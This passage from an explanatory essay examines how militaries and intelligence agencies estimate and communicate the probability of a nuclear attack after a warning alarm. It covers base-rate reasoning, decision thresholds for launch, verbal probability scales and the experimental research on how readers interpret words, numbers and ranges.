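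Blair also reported that NORAD worried saboteurs might have caused an unexplained sensor outage, and was prepared to treat an outage in a nuclear crisis as a positive indication of attack. Combined with the two-source rule, this could apparently have produced high confidence when no sensor had detected a missile. The likelihood ratio of an outage depends on how often sensors fail for ordinary reasons, and may be close to 1.

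A crisis can also change the sensors' likelihood ratios. If commanders accept weaker evidence to save time, false alarms become more frequent just as attacks become more probable. The peacetime figure of 9,500 would then overstate the danger.

### Published models of false warning

Several researchers have modelled the related question of how often false warnings might lead to war. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's false-alarm data and assumed that both superpowers would adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis, meaning they would fire before the incoming missiles arrived. They concluded that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

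The result depends on what counts as a false alarm. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every missile display conference, the routine first stage of review, as a false alarm, which NORAD did not do. She thought the number of conferences had risen partly because sensors were more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for holding one. Using her own model, she found accidental war "not very probable" if leaders waited for stronger evidence of an attack, but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

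These models are also very sensitive to time. In the earlier model, a false alarm becomes fatal if officers fail to resolve it before the deadline for launching. Barrett and colleagues use a similar step for crises, although they don't assume that leaders will then launch automatically. If alarms take *y* minutes on average to resolve and leaders have *w* minutes, the chance that a given alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is:

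$$P(\text{unresolved})=e^{-w/y}$$

Suppose alarms take two minutes to resolve on average. At 255 display conferences a year, the highest rate in the 1977–1983 data, a 30-day crisis would include about 21 alarms. The chance that at least one remains unresolved is about 13% if ten minutes are available for each, and about 65% if six minutes are. Barrett and colleagues point out that they had little data to support this formula, so its precise outputs should be treated with suspicion.

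In their June 2013 preprint, which differs significantly from the published version, they estimated the probability that the US or Russia launches because of a false warning at an average of 2% a year, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders never believed an alarm in calm times, the average would fall to 1%. About half of the modelled risk therefore comes from leaders believing alarms in calm times, when the low base rate of attacks gives them the most reason for doubt. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time, the median would fall to 0.3%.

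The probability that a leader launches is the weakest part of the model. The paper identifies only one alarm, in 1995, that led a president to consider an immediate nuclear response, and he didn't launch. The researchers start by treating every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then update on the cases. One case without a launch gives an average probability of one in three, which mostly reflects the starting assumption. They recognise this weakness and recommend paying more attention to ranges and trends than to specific values.

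*Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) compared four policies: launch on impact, on attack assessment, under attack and on warning. For each policy, it calculated the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond to a real attack because the warning system had failed or the attack had destroyed some of the forces. Moving away from launch on impact raises the first probability and lowers the second, so choosing a policy requires judging how bad each error would be.

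### When is the probability high enough to act?

Decision theory has a simple rule for that trade-off. Let *p* be the probability of an attack after the alarm, $C_f$ the cost of acting on a false alarm and $C_m$ the cost of ignoring a real attack. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_f$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $pC_m$. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

$$p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

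Standley and colleagues use the same rule in a rearranged form, with a minimum likelihood ratio in place of a minimum probability.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a mistaken nuclear launch is 99 times as bad as ignoring a real attack, the threshold is 99%, and the 90% probability of an attack after the crisis alarm is too low to justify launching. A needless bomber take-off does less harm because the crews can turn back. If ignoring an attack is 2,000 times as bad as a needless take-off, the threshold is about 0.05%, so even the 0.1% probability after the calm alarm justifies take-off, though not a launch.

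Applying the rule to a retaliatory launch is much harder, mainly because nobody can credibly quantify the harm involved. Standley and colleagues measure it in deaths and fit a curve to past wars. The expected number of deaths per year keeps rising with the size of the war, even though larger wars are less probable. They conclude that no achievable false-alarm probability could justify launch on warning if there is no upper limit on the size of the retaliation. They make an exception when sensors can establish an upper limit on the attack, such as ten missiles that could each kill at most a million people. But the exception also requires a limit on the harm from a mistaken launch, which would depend partly on how the other side responded.

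Their figure for $C_m$ also seems too high. It is the full death toll of an attack, but retaliation doesn't stop missiles already in flight. $C_m$ should include only the losses a launch would prevent, such as the destruction of missiles still in their silos. Another study summarised by the James Martin Center concluded that enough US forces would survive to guarantee massive retaliation, even if delayed. If that's right, $C_m$ is smaller than it looks and the threshold for launching is higher.

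The consequences of smaller actions are also uncertain. Standley and colleagues note that launching bombers on a false alarm could force the enemy to decide whether to launch on warning, so $C_f$ may be much higher than the cost of fuel alone.

The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an analyst decides in each period whether to issue an alert or gather more information, given the lead time a response needs. In the crisis example, a radar report due in three minutes could raise the probability from 90% to near certainty or lower it to about a third. The report is worth waiting for unless the delay would make it too late to respond.

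The rule assumes that retaliation is the correct response to a real attack. People who think it is wrong to kill millions of people in return would reject that assumption and not consider any probability high enough to justify retaliating.

### The likelihood ratio, the final probability or both

The case for reporting only the likelihood ratio is that it keeps the evidence separate from political judgement. Technical staff can estimate how often their sensors are wrong, and the leader can combine their figure with everything else the leader knows. Many forensic scientists do this in court. They report how strongly a DNA match supports a claim and leave the judge or jury to weigh it with the other evidence.

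The main objection is that the recipient may skip the second step. "This alarm is 9,500 times more probable if we are under attack" makes an attack sound almost certain, although its probability in the calm example is 0.1%. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) illustrates it with a search for signals from extraterrestrials. In the example, 10 of a million signals are artificial, and an algorithm recognises an artificial signal 99.9% of the time. If the algorithm also mislabelled one natural signal in 1,000, it would produce about 1,000 false detections, and only about 1% of its detections would be correct.

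Experiments since the 1970s have repeatedly found base-rate neglect, including among doctors interpreting test results. They have also generally found that more people reach the right answer when they see natural frequencies, which are counts of cases, instead of percentages. In this format, the calm example becomes, "In 10 million hours like this one, we would expect one attack, which the system would probably detect, and about 1,000 false alarms." The crisis example becomes, "In 10,000 hours like this one, we would expect ten attacks, nine or ten of which would set off the alarm, and one false alarm." Decision-makers don't have to multiply by the base rate because the counts already include it.

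Many people still get the answer wrong with natural frequencies, and most of the experiments used medical or everyday problems with far less at stake. A leader could also reasonably ask where the counts came from, since nobody has observed 10 million comparable hours of nuclear peace, whereas a doctor can point to thousands of real patients.

Reporting only the final probability saves the leader from doing arithmetic in a hurry. But it hides the base rate, so a leader with better information can't correct that rate, and a leader who doesn't know that the rate already accounts for the crisis may count the crisis twice.

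Giving the probability of an attack both before and after the alarm avoids most of these problems. In the calm example, a report might read: "Before this alarm we put the chance of an attack this hour at 1 in 10 million. The alarm raises it to about 1 in 1,000. Both figures already include the political situation." A leader who thinks the first figure is ten times too low can then work out that the second should be about 1 in 100. This seems the best of the three options in theory, but it takes longer to read out, and no public experiment appears to have compared the three with leaders facing a nuclear warning.

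## Expressing likelihood in words

Intelligence analysts usually prefer to express probability to leaders in words such as "likely" or "remote chance", called estimative terms, and seldom give a figure such as "1 in 1,000". Estimative terms are quick to say and sound clear, but people can agree on a term while having very different probabilities in mind.

### "Serious possibility" and "a fair chance"

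The best-known example dates from March 1951, when American intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union and its allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". The CIA's Office of National Estimates had drafted the document. Sherman Kent, a senior member of the office, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days after it appeared, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

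Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind. Each gave a different answer, ranging from about 20% to about 80%. They had all worked on the text, and so had about twenty specialists from other agencies, but nobody had noticed the disagreement. This was the office's 29th estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the board had really agreed on any of the others.

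The phrase also made it hard to report a change in the odds. When the agencies reviewed the estimate in May, they thought Yugoslavia's neighbours had become better able to attack with little or no warning. They wrote that this gave "added emphasis" to their conclusion, but they still called an attack "a serious possibility". A reader couldn't tell whether the probability had risen from 20% to 30%, had risen from 65% to 75%, or had hardly changed.

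Ten years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, reviewed an early version of the CIA plan that led to the failed Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961. The plan was to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro, and the Joint Chiefs wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Their memorandum gives no odds, and "fair" can mean anything from mediocre to good.

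A phrase like this also makes it easy to miss the memorandum's conditions. The chiefs viewed the landing itself favourably, although they called its logistics "marginal at best". But they wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. Suppose they had put the landing's chance of success at 80% and the chance of an uprising or reinforcements after a successful landing at 40%. A reader could have multiplied the two to get a 32% chance for the whole plan, which can't be done with "favorable" and "fair".

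Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, had tried to prevent this kind of confusion by tying words to odds. They first listed eleven phrases and gave each a number, but found that the distinctions were finer than their evidence could justify. So they started from the numbers and settled on five terms: "almost certain" for about 93%, "probable" for about 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for about 30% and "almost certainly not" for about 7%. Each had a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds they couldn't estimate, and banned any modifier in front of it, which ruled out "serious possibility".

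Some colleagues liked the chart and others laughed at it. Kent gave up on getting the whole community to adopt a fixed vocabulary, partly because nobody could stop a CIA director from rewriting a sentence in his own words. He also warned readers about negative terms. When analysts called an event "unlikely", he explained, they meant it had about a one in four chance of happening. Even an event that was "almost certain" not to happen could have a 5% chance, which would be alarmingly high for a nuclear attack.

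### Official scales

Several intelligence organisations have since adopted numerically bounded schemes, official lists that tie each estimative term to a range of percentages. The American list is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces its ranges as issued in January 2015. NATO's list comes from its 2016 intelligence doctrine. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues) compares the American list with an older one from Britain's Defence Intelligence and shows that the two differ on every term.

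| Term | United States, 2015 | NATO, 2016 | UK Defence Intelligence, older list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote, or almost no chance | 1–5% | Not used | Under 10% |
| Very or highly unlikely | 5–20% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 10–40% | 15–20% |
| Realistic possibility | Not used | Not used | 25–50% |
| Even chance | 45–55% | 40–60% | Not used |
| Likely | 55–80% | 60–90% | 55–70% |
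| Very or highly likely | 80–95% | Over 90% | 75–85% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Not used | Over 90% |

An analyst who puts the chance of an event at 85% should write "very likely" under the American scheme and "likely" under NATO's. The older British list also had gaps, so an analyst who put the chance at 12% had no term for it. Britain's later scheme for its whole intelligence community, the probability yardstick, kept the term "realistic possibility". That term seems little better than "serious possibility", and Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, call it especially vague.

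For nuclear warning, these scales are weakest at the two ends. In the earlier worked example, an alarm in calm times implied a 0.1% probability of attack, and sending bombers into the air was worthwhile above about 0.05%. NATO's "highly unlikely" covers both 0.1% and 0.01%, so a commander who heard the term wouldn't know whether the probability was above that threshold. The American list has no term for anything below 1%.

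There is a similar problem at high probabilities. If launching missiles required a 99% probability of attack, NATO's "highly likely" would cover both 92%, which is too low, and 99.5%, which is enough. The American scheme has no term for probabilities above 99%. The designers had little reason to include such fine distinctions, because intelligence analysts mostly assess political and military developments, where they would rarely be justified.

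### What readers think the terms mean

An official scale helps only if readers use it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this with 924 volunteers from the general public, just over half of them Australian. Each volunteer read eight sentences from real US intelligence reports, which used "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" twice each. After each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the reports' authors meant.

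The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into four groups. One group saw only the sentences. Another could click on a link to the official American table, and a third could see the range for a term by moving the mouse over it. The last group saw the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". The researchers then compared each volunteer's range with the official one:

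$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{width of the part that both ranges share}}{\text{width from the lowest to the highest point of either range}}$$

This measure penalises readers for being precise. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is entirely within the official range of 55–80%, but scores only 15/25, or 60%. In their re-analysis of the same data, Mandel and Irwin instead calculated the share of the reader's range that fell inside the official one, which gives this reader 100%. They also dropped answers in which the lowest estimate was above the highest, whereas Wintle and colleagues had kept these answers and reordered the estimates.

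| What the volunteers saw | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, re-analysis | Best estimates within the official range, original analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on moving the mouse | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The new measure raised all the scores but hardly changed the comparison between formats. Publishing a table of definitions helped only a little, mostly because people rarely looked at it. Only 47% of the volunteers with a link clicked on it, and those who did used it for an average of two sentences out of eight. A president listening to officers on a secure line would be in much the same position as the volunteers who saw only the term, unless an adviser read out the range.

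Even when they could see the range, volunteers gave a best estimate outside it nearly a fifth of the time. Some were probably careless, and others may have doubted that the authors meant the range in brackets. Volunteers also disagreed more about negative terms. Their best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely". This is a problem for warning officers, who would presumably use negative terms for most alarms.

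Mandel and Irwin then ran their own experiment to find out whether readers need the words at all. They showed NATO's scale to people in the United States and Canada and analysed 1,202 responses. Each participant read one invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, half of whom might survive (or, in another version, die). The forecast used a term ("likely"), a range ("a 60% - 90% chance") or both, and participants estimated the probability that the analyst had in mind. Among people who had seen the full scale, the average overlap between their estimates and NATO's ranges was 40% with words alone, 72% with both and 75% with numbers alone. The difference between 72% and 75% could easily be due to chance.

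Readers understood the words even less well than these averages suggest. The median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%, so the typical reader learned almost nothing about whether the event was expected to happen. About 37% of the people who saw only a term gave an estimate between 49% and 51%, compared with 6% of those who saw only numbers. Many of these answers may have meant "I don't know", but agreement was still lower for words than for numbers after the researchers removed them.

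This is much worse than in the earlier study, where volunteers put "likely" at 73% and "unlikely" at 29% on average. The wording of the forecast may have contributed, since "half of these civilians" could prompt people to answer 50%. But *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports an average of 48% for "unlikely" in a scenario about company shares that did not mention a half. Both experiments used a paid online panel, whereas the earlier volunteers had signed up to hear about a research project and may have been more attentive. A president with a good briefing would probably do better than the panel, but nobody has tested this.

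### Scales that follow readers' own usage

If readers won't learn the official meanings, officials could change the scale to match what readers already take the phrases to mean. Ho and colleagues tried this with 34 Canadian intelligence analysts. For each of eight phrases, the analysts rated how well it described a probability of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The researchers averaged the ratings to get a curve for each phrase, which peaks at the probability the phrase fits best. They set the boundary between neighbouring phrases where their curves crossed.

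They then checked the new scale against the judgements of 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of these judgements fell within its ranges, compared with 53% for the American list and 56% for the British list. For most phrases, the analysts' judgements agreed better with the American list than with the British one. In a similar test with the public, official ranges from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, matched about a quarter of people's readings, while scales based on readers' usage matched 40% to 50%.

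The samples of analysts were small. Basing a scale on readers' usage improves agreement, but it also makes the categories broad at the extremes, where that usage is broad. The climate panel uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%, but the scales based on the public's readings extended it to 15%. The probability that best fitted "remote chance" averaged 23% among the Canadian analysts and 17% among the British. These averages are far above the American range of 1–5%, although a few very high answers probably raised them.

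A warning command can't accept a scale on which "remote chance" might mean 15%. Wintle and colleagues suggest that people who deal with rare events may need to reserve certain words for narrow ranges such as 0–1%. They add that a scale with more than seven terms may be too hard to remember. In any case, a command that wants to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000 will run out of words that readers can tell apart.

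Language models could add to the confusion if warning centres use them to draft reports. A model learns the word "unlikely" from many writers who meant different things by it, and it may not follow an official scale even when its instructions include one. Developers could check this by asking a model for both a term and a percentage in many test cases and counting how often the percentage falls within the scale's range for that term. This would test whether the model uses the scale correctly, but not whether its percentages are well calibrated.

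### Severe outcomes and implied advice

Readers also interpret the same term differently depending on what it describes. Wintle and colleagues note that interpretations of ambiguous terms are especially sensitive to how severe or memorable the consequences are, so the same word may convey different probabilities for an infection and a death. People often assign a term a higher probability when the outcome is worse.

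Psychologists have suggested two main reasons why people take the same word to mean a higher likelihood when the outcome is more serious. Underestimating a serious danger usually does more harm than overestimating it, so readers may lean towards a higher estimate. They may also suspect that the speaker is softening bad news. A doctor who says a tumour is "possibly" malignant may sound more worried than one who says a cold sore will "possibly" come back.

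Rarity tends to have the opposite effect, because people take a "slight chance" of a rare event to be smaller than a "slight chance" of a common one. A nuclear attack is extremely severe and extremely rare, so it's hard to predict how a leader would read "unlikely". Training may not help much. Wintle and colleagues cite research showing that weather forecasters, who learn to associate particular numbers with particular phrases, still vary their interpretations with context as much as other people do.

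Mandel and Irwin found no difference in how people interpreted a likelihood term when a forecast mentioned civilians dying instead of surviving. But both versions described the same disaster, so the study didn't test whether worse outcomes change the interpretation.

Words can also imply advice the speaker didn't intend. "There is some chance that this is an attack" and "It is doubtful that this is an attack" could both describe a probability of 20%, but the first emphasizes the possibility of an attack and suggests getting ready, while the second emphasizes the reasons for doubt and suggests standing down. Wintle and colleagues describe a medical experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of being effective as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although other people had assigned both phrases the same probability.

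Collins and Mandel studied how the choice between words and percentages affects trust in a forecaster. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, a financial adviser forecast whether a company's shares would rise substantially, using either a word ("unlikely" or "likely") or a roughly equivalent percentage. Participants imagined following the forecast, which meant not investing if the probability was low, and then learned how the shares had performed. They then rated the adviser's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how far they would trust the adviser in future.

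When an adviser gave a low probability that shares would rise and they rose anyway, people thought less of the adviser for saying "unlikely" than for giving a percentage, but when the shares fell, they thought more of the adviser for saying "unlikely". For high probabilities, the format made no difference. In the second experiment, participants said that "unlikely" conveyed a recommendation more clearly than it conveyed a probability, while "about a 25% chance" conveyed a probability more clearly than a recommendation. The adviser's credibility also depended far more on whether the implied advice had turned out well than on the numerical accuracy of the forecast, which had almost no effect of its own.

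Losing money in an imaginary investment is very different from facing a missile alarm. But if the same tendency applies, an officer who calls an attack "unlikely" will be blamed more harshly for being wrong than one who says "20%", and may be tempted to say "possible" instead. Collins and Mandel recommend stating the forecast as a number and giving any advice separately, with reasons. This would suit a missile conference, where a president needs to know whether an officer is estimating the odds or urging a response.

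### Why many analysts still prefer words

Kent nicknamed the defenders of flexible language "poets" and counted himself among the "mathematicians". One of the poets told him that fixed definitions gave language "a bogus precision". The poets thought human affairs were too uncertain for an analyst to convey more than a general sense of what may happen, and that an analyst could do this with a phrase like "may well" without pretending to know the odds. Kent thought such phrases let analysts suggest odds while avoiding responsibility for them. But he admitted that the poets had one very good argument, which was that many readers are poets too and won't notice the exact meaning of a carefully chosen term.

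Ho and colleagues write that people overwhelmingly prefer to express uncertainty in words, which they find more intuitive. But Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which the people receiving the information tended to prefer numbers. Vague words are harder to check against what happened, which may be part of their appeal to analysts who expect criticism.

The worry about false precision is more serious. A figure such as 63% can look like the result of a calculation when it is only someone's judgement. But an analyst can give a range instead. "60% to 90%" is as vague as NATO's "likely", but readers can see how vague it is. One Canadian intelligence unit put numbers beside its terms from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its director reported, in an account summarised by Wintle and colleagues, that staff at first feared the figures would look scientific, but got used to them and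 gave more attention to their judgements.

A related argument for using words is that they suit vague evidence. Kent reserved "possible" for cases where he had no basis for odds. The probability of nuclear attack may be such a case, since plausible base rates differ by a factor of thousands. But "highly unlikely" could describe the estimate from almost any base rate for a calm period, so the phrase hides this disagreement from the leader. An analyst can instead give the range of estimates and state separately how good the evidence is.

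Some officials also doubt that their readers can handle numbers. Mandel and Irwin found that less numerate people had more trouble matching the official ranges in general, so using a scale of defined terms instead of numbers doesn't remove the difficulty for them.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the words alongside numbers. Ho and colleagues recommend using both when the evidence doesn't justify numbers alone, because this suits people with different preferences. Mandel and Irwin see a risk in using both. If a report reads "It is likely [55%-80%]" that a country will attack next week, the brackets only define "likely", but a reader could easily take them as the analyst's own range for this attack. The analyst might believe 75% to 85%, which spans two official terms. Using numbers alone avoids this problem, and in their experiment it did not reduce agreement.

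Mandel and Irwin concede that they can't recommend against words where ease matters more than transparency, and they think an official scale may then be better than none. This exception doesn't seem to cover a missile conference. Officers there speak aloud and have only minutes, but saying "about five percent" takes no longer than saying "very unlikely".

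## Numbers, ranges and separate confidence ratings

The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs plan had "a fair chance" of success. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, who study the value of precise probability estimates, the officers had privately agreed that the chance was about 30%. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the Joint Chiefs' report, thought readers would take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

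Writing "30%" would have prevented this misunderstanding. But Kennedy still wouldn't have known how good the evidence was, how much the officers disagreed or whether another week's work might change their minds. Analysts try to convey these things with ranges and separate confidence ratings, but both are easy to misread.

### Combining estimates

People can also calculate more easily with single figures than with words such as "fair". *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments with 213, 201, 26 and 343 people, including some intelligence analysts. Participants averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Those who saw single figures such as ".75" were more accurate and more consistent than those who saw words, even after the researchers accounted for calculator use. This was partly because they were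 more likely to calculate rather than guess.

In the fourth experiment, ranges such as ".70 to .80" gave no advantage over words, probably because a range doubles the work. Multiplying four probabilities of "70 to 80%" means working out both 0.7⁴ and 0.8⁴, which gives 24% to 41%. That range is too wide unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. Ranges help readers understand what a term means, but someone who has to combine several estimates in a hurry needs single figures, or staff who have already combined them.

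People also seem to combine words differently from numbers when several sources agree. *Numbers average up but words pile on* (2019), a forum post, quotes an example from a paper on combining forecasts. A traveller who reads on two websites that there is a 60% chance of a fare rise will typically still think the chance is 60%. If both sites call a rise "likely", the traveller treats each as a separate positive signal and concludes that it is "very likely". A president who hears two officers call an attack "likely" could make the same mistake, even if both officers were reading the same display.

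Averaging analysts' estimates can be wrong too. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that one country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. If they shared what they knew, both would presumably go higher. Bayes' rule gives about 84% if the two pieces of evidence are independent, far above the average of 35%. A leader's staff therefore need to know whether two figures rest on the same evidence before combining them.

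### Do numbers create false precision?

Others besides Kent's "poets" have objected to bogus precision. Mark Lowenthal warns in his textbook on intelligence that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. If the objection is right, a leader who hears "65%" may take bigger risks than one who hears "likely", or may stop asking for more information too soon.

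Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested these predictions on 407 national security officials, most of them US officers around the rank of colonel, and about 3,000 members of the public. In the first experiment, participants read about decisions such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue, with the probabilities randomly presented as words or percentages. They then rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

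| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support for acting with numbers instead of words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | Hostage rescue, drone strike, military aid | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| 199 officials | Hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | Hostage rescue, drone strike, military aid | −0.45 |

Numbers didn't make any of these groups more eager to act. They made participants more willing to wait, most clearly the 199 officials, whose average support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. These results are good evidence against the predicted rush to action.

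The study is weaker evidence that numbers make officials more cautious. Among the 208 officials, the only clear drop was in the middle version of the hostage scenario, which was also the version that the other 199 saw. In that version, the researchers replaced "unlikely" civilian casualties with a 35% chance of them, but in earlier work they cite, people took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. So the officials who saw numbers may have been reacting mostly to a higher risk of killing civilians rather than to the precision of the numbers.

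Both versions also told participants that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. A machine's score may come without that caveat, and 0.97 on a screen looks more like a measurement than an analyst's "65 percent" does. False precision could therefore still be a problem in missile warning.

In the second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves, for questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. They used either percentages or a list of seven terms. To compare the two fairly, Friedman and colleagues converted both kinds of answer to the same set of values before scoring them. The officials' Brier scores were 14% worse when they used numbers. Under other scoring methods, the gap ranged from 6% to 17%.

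The cause was overconfidence. Officials' estimates were on average 26 percentage points away from 50% when they used numbers and 19 points away when they used words. Someone who is nearly sure may write 95% but choose "very likely" from a list, and that phrase also covers much lower probabilities. Most of the gap came from the least accurate officials. It fell to 5% without the worst quarter, and there was no clear gap among those who did better than the median.

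The evidence so far suggests that people have more trouble producing numerical estimates than reading them. If an officer in a warning centre says "99%" when the evidence justifies 90%, the estimate could cross a threshold for launching missiles. Training seems to help. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements of uncertainty. Training people to judge risks of 1 in 1,000 is probably harder, because they would need thousands of practice questions to learn how accurate they were.

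### Three kinds of range

A range in a warning report can mean three different things:

| Example | What the range describes |
|---|---|
| "8 to 12 missiles" | Uncertainty about a measured quantity |
| "A 40 to 80% chance of attack" | Uncertainty or disagreement about a probability |
| "Likely (60–90%)" | The official definition of a word |

Someone may later be able to check an estimate of the number of missiles against the true number, but nobody can check the probability of an attack this way, because an attack either happens or doesn't. The range in brackets after a probability term is the same in every report that uses the term, but Mandel and Irwin warned that readers can mistake it for the analyst's own estimate.

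Statisticians often give a 95% confidence interval for a measured quantity such as a missile count or the distance to an impact point. If the sensors repeated the measurements many times and the software computed a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. People often misread the 95%, which describes the method, as the probability that the true value lies inside the particular interval on the screen.

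When real launches are rare, intervals that are usually right can still be wrong almost every time they indicate missiles. Suppose that a system's intervals contain the true number of missiles 95% of the time, whatever that number is. It takes 10,000 readings in a calm period. There are no missiles in 9,999 of them, and five in the other. In about 500 of the empty readings, noise produces an interval that excludes zero, such as "3 to 7 missiles". The real launch probably produces a similar interval. So when an officer sees an interval that excludes zero, the chance that it contains the true number is only about 1 in 500.

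Statisticians use Bayes' rule to calculate a credible interval, which has a specified probability of containing the value. The calculation requires a base rate, which is difficult to choose. Prediction sets list possible explanations instead of values. Like confidence intervals, they usually come with a guarantee about how often the method succeeds over many cases.

Both kinds of interval are also reliable only if the model behind them is right. In 1979, simulated missiles from a training tape appeared on NORAD's displays. An interval for the number of missiles could have been narrow and completely wrong, because the software did not account for the possibility that the data came from a tape. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) point out in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that most statistical models depend on debatable assumptions, so their intervals rarely capture all of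 the uncertainty.

### "60%" and "40 to 80%"

A president who hears that the chance of an attack is "40 to 80%" may feel much less sure than one who hears "60%". Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the two statements should lead to the same decision if the president has to choose now and has no reason to favour either end of the range.

They use an example with two urns. In one, 40% of the marbles are red, and in the other, 80% are. Someone who draws a marble without knowing which urn is which has a 60% chance of getting a red one:

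$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.4+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.8=0.6$$

If there is reason to think the higher figure is twice as credible as the lower one, the answer becomes 67%. The earlier rule for deciding whether to act also depends only on the average probability of an attack, because each option's expected loss changes linearly with that probability.

Many people resist this and prefer to bet on known odds. The economist Daniel Ellsberg compared an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles to one with an unknown mix. People will often pay extra to bet on red from the known urn, which implies that they think red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown one. But they will also pay extra to bet on black from the known urn, and the two colors can't both have less than a 50% chance in the unknown one.

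Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that caution should affect judgements of how bad each outcome would be, but not estimates of its probability. In missile warning, for example, a "cautious" estimate could mean rounding the probability of an attack up to guard against missing one, or down to guard against a mistaken launch.

The average isn't always obvious from the ends of a range, especially for rare events. If plausible base rates run from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, the midpoint is about 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the higher figure. But if the higher figure has a 1% chance of being right and the lower one has a 99% chance, the average is about 1 in 100,000. A leader who hears only the two ends can't tell which average to use, so the analysts should supply it.

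In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA team tracking him put the probability at 95%. Most people in one meeting seemed to be at about 80%, and the CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. A "Red Team", whose job was to question the evidence, said 40% or even 30%. Obama reportedly complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty. After the raid he described it on television as "a 55-45 situation", as quoted in KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014).

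Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. They think Obama gave too much weight to the lowest estimates, which came from people told to be sceptical. The 95% may also have deserved less weight, because some officials thought the team leader had become too attached to the theory. They recommend that a staff member weight the estimates by credibility and give the president one figure. Bin Laden was in the compound, but that doesn't show which estimate was best, because every adviser had considered it possible.

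A single "69%" would have left out the reasons for the disagreement, though. When Obama asked why the estimates differed so much, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after a run of successes, whereas he had seen analysts use circumstantial evidence and get Iraq's weapons programmes wrong. In their later paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser report that this discussion was important in framing Obama's choice. One figure followed by the main reason for disagreement would probably have helped Obama more than either the figure or the list of estimates alone.

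Obama had months to ask such questions, but in a missile conference there may be no time for them, which strengthens the case for giving one combined figure. Officials would have to agree beforehand on who combines the estimates and how.

### Rating analytic confidence separately

American intelligence agencies tell analysts to report analytic confidence, usually as low, moderate or high, separately from likelihood. Their guidelines base confidence ratings on factors such as the quality and number of sources, gaps in knowledge, the risk of deception and the strength of the reasoning.

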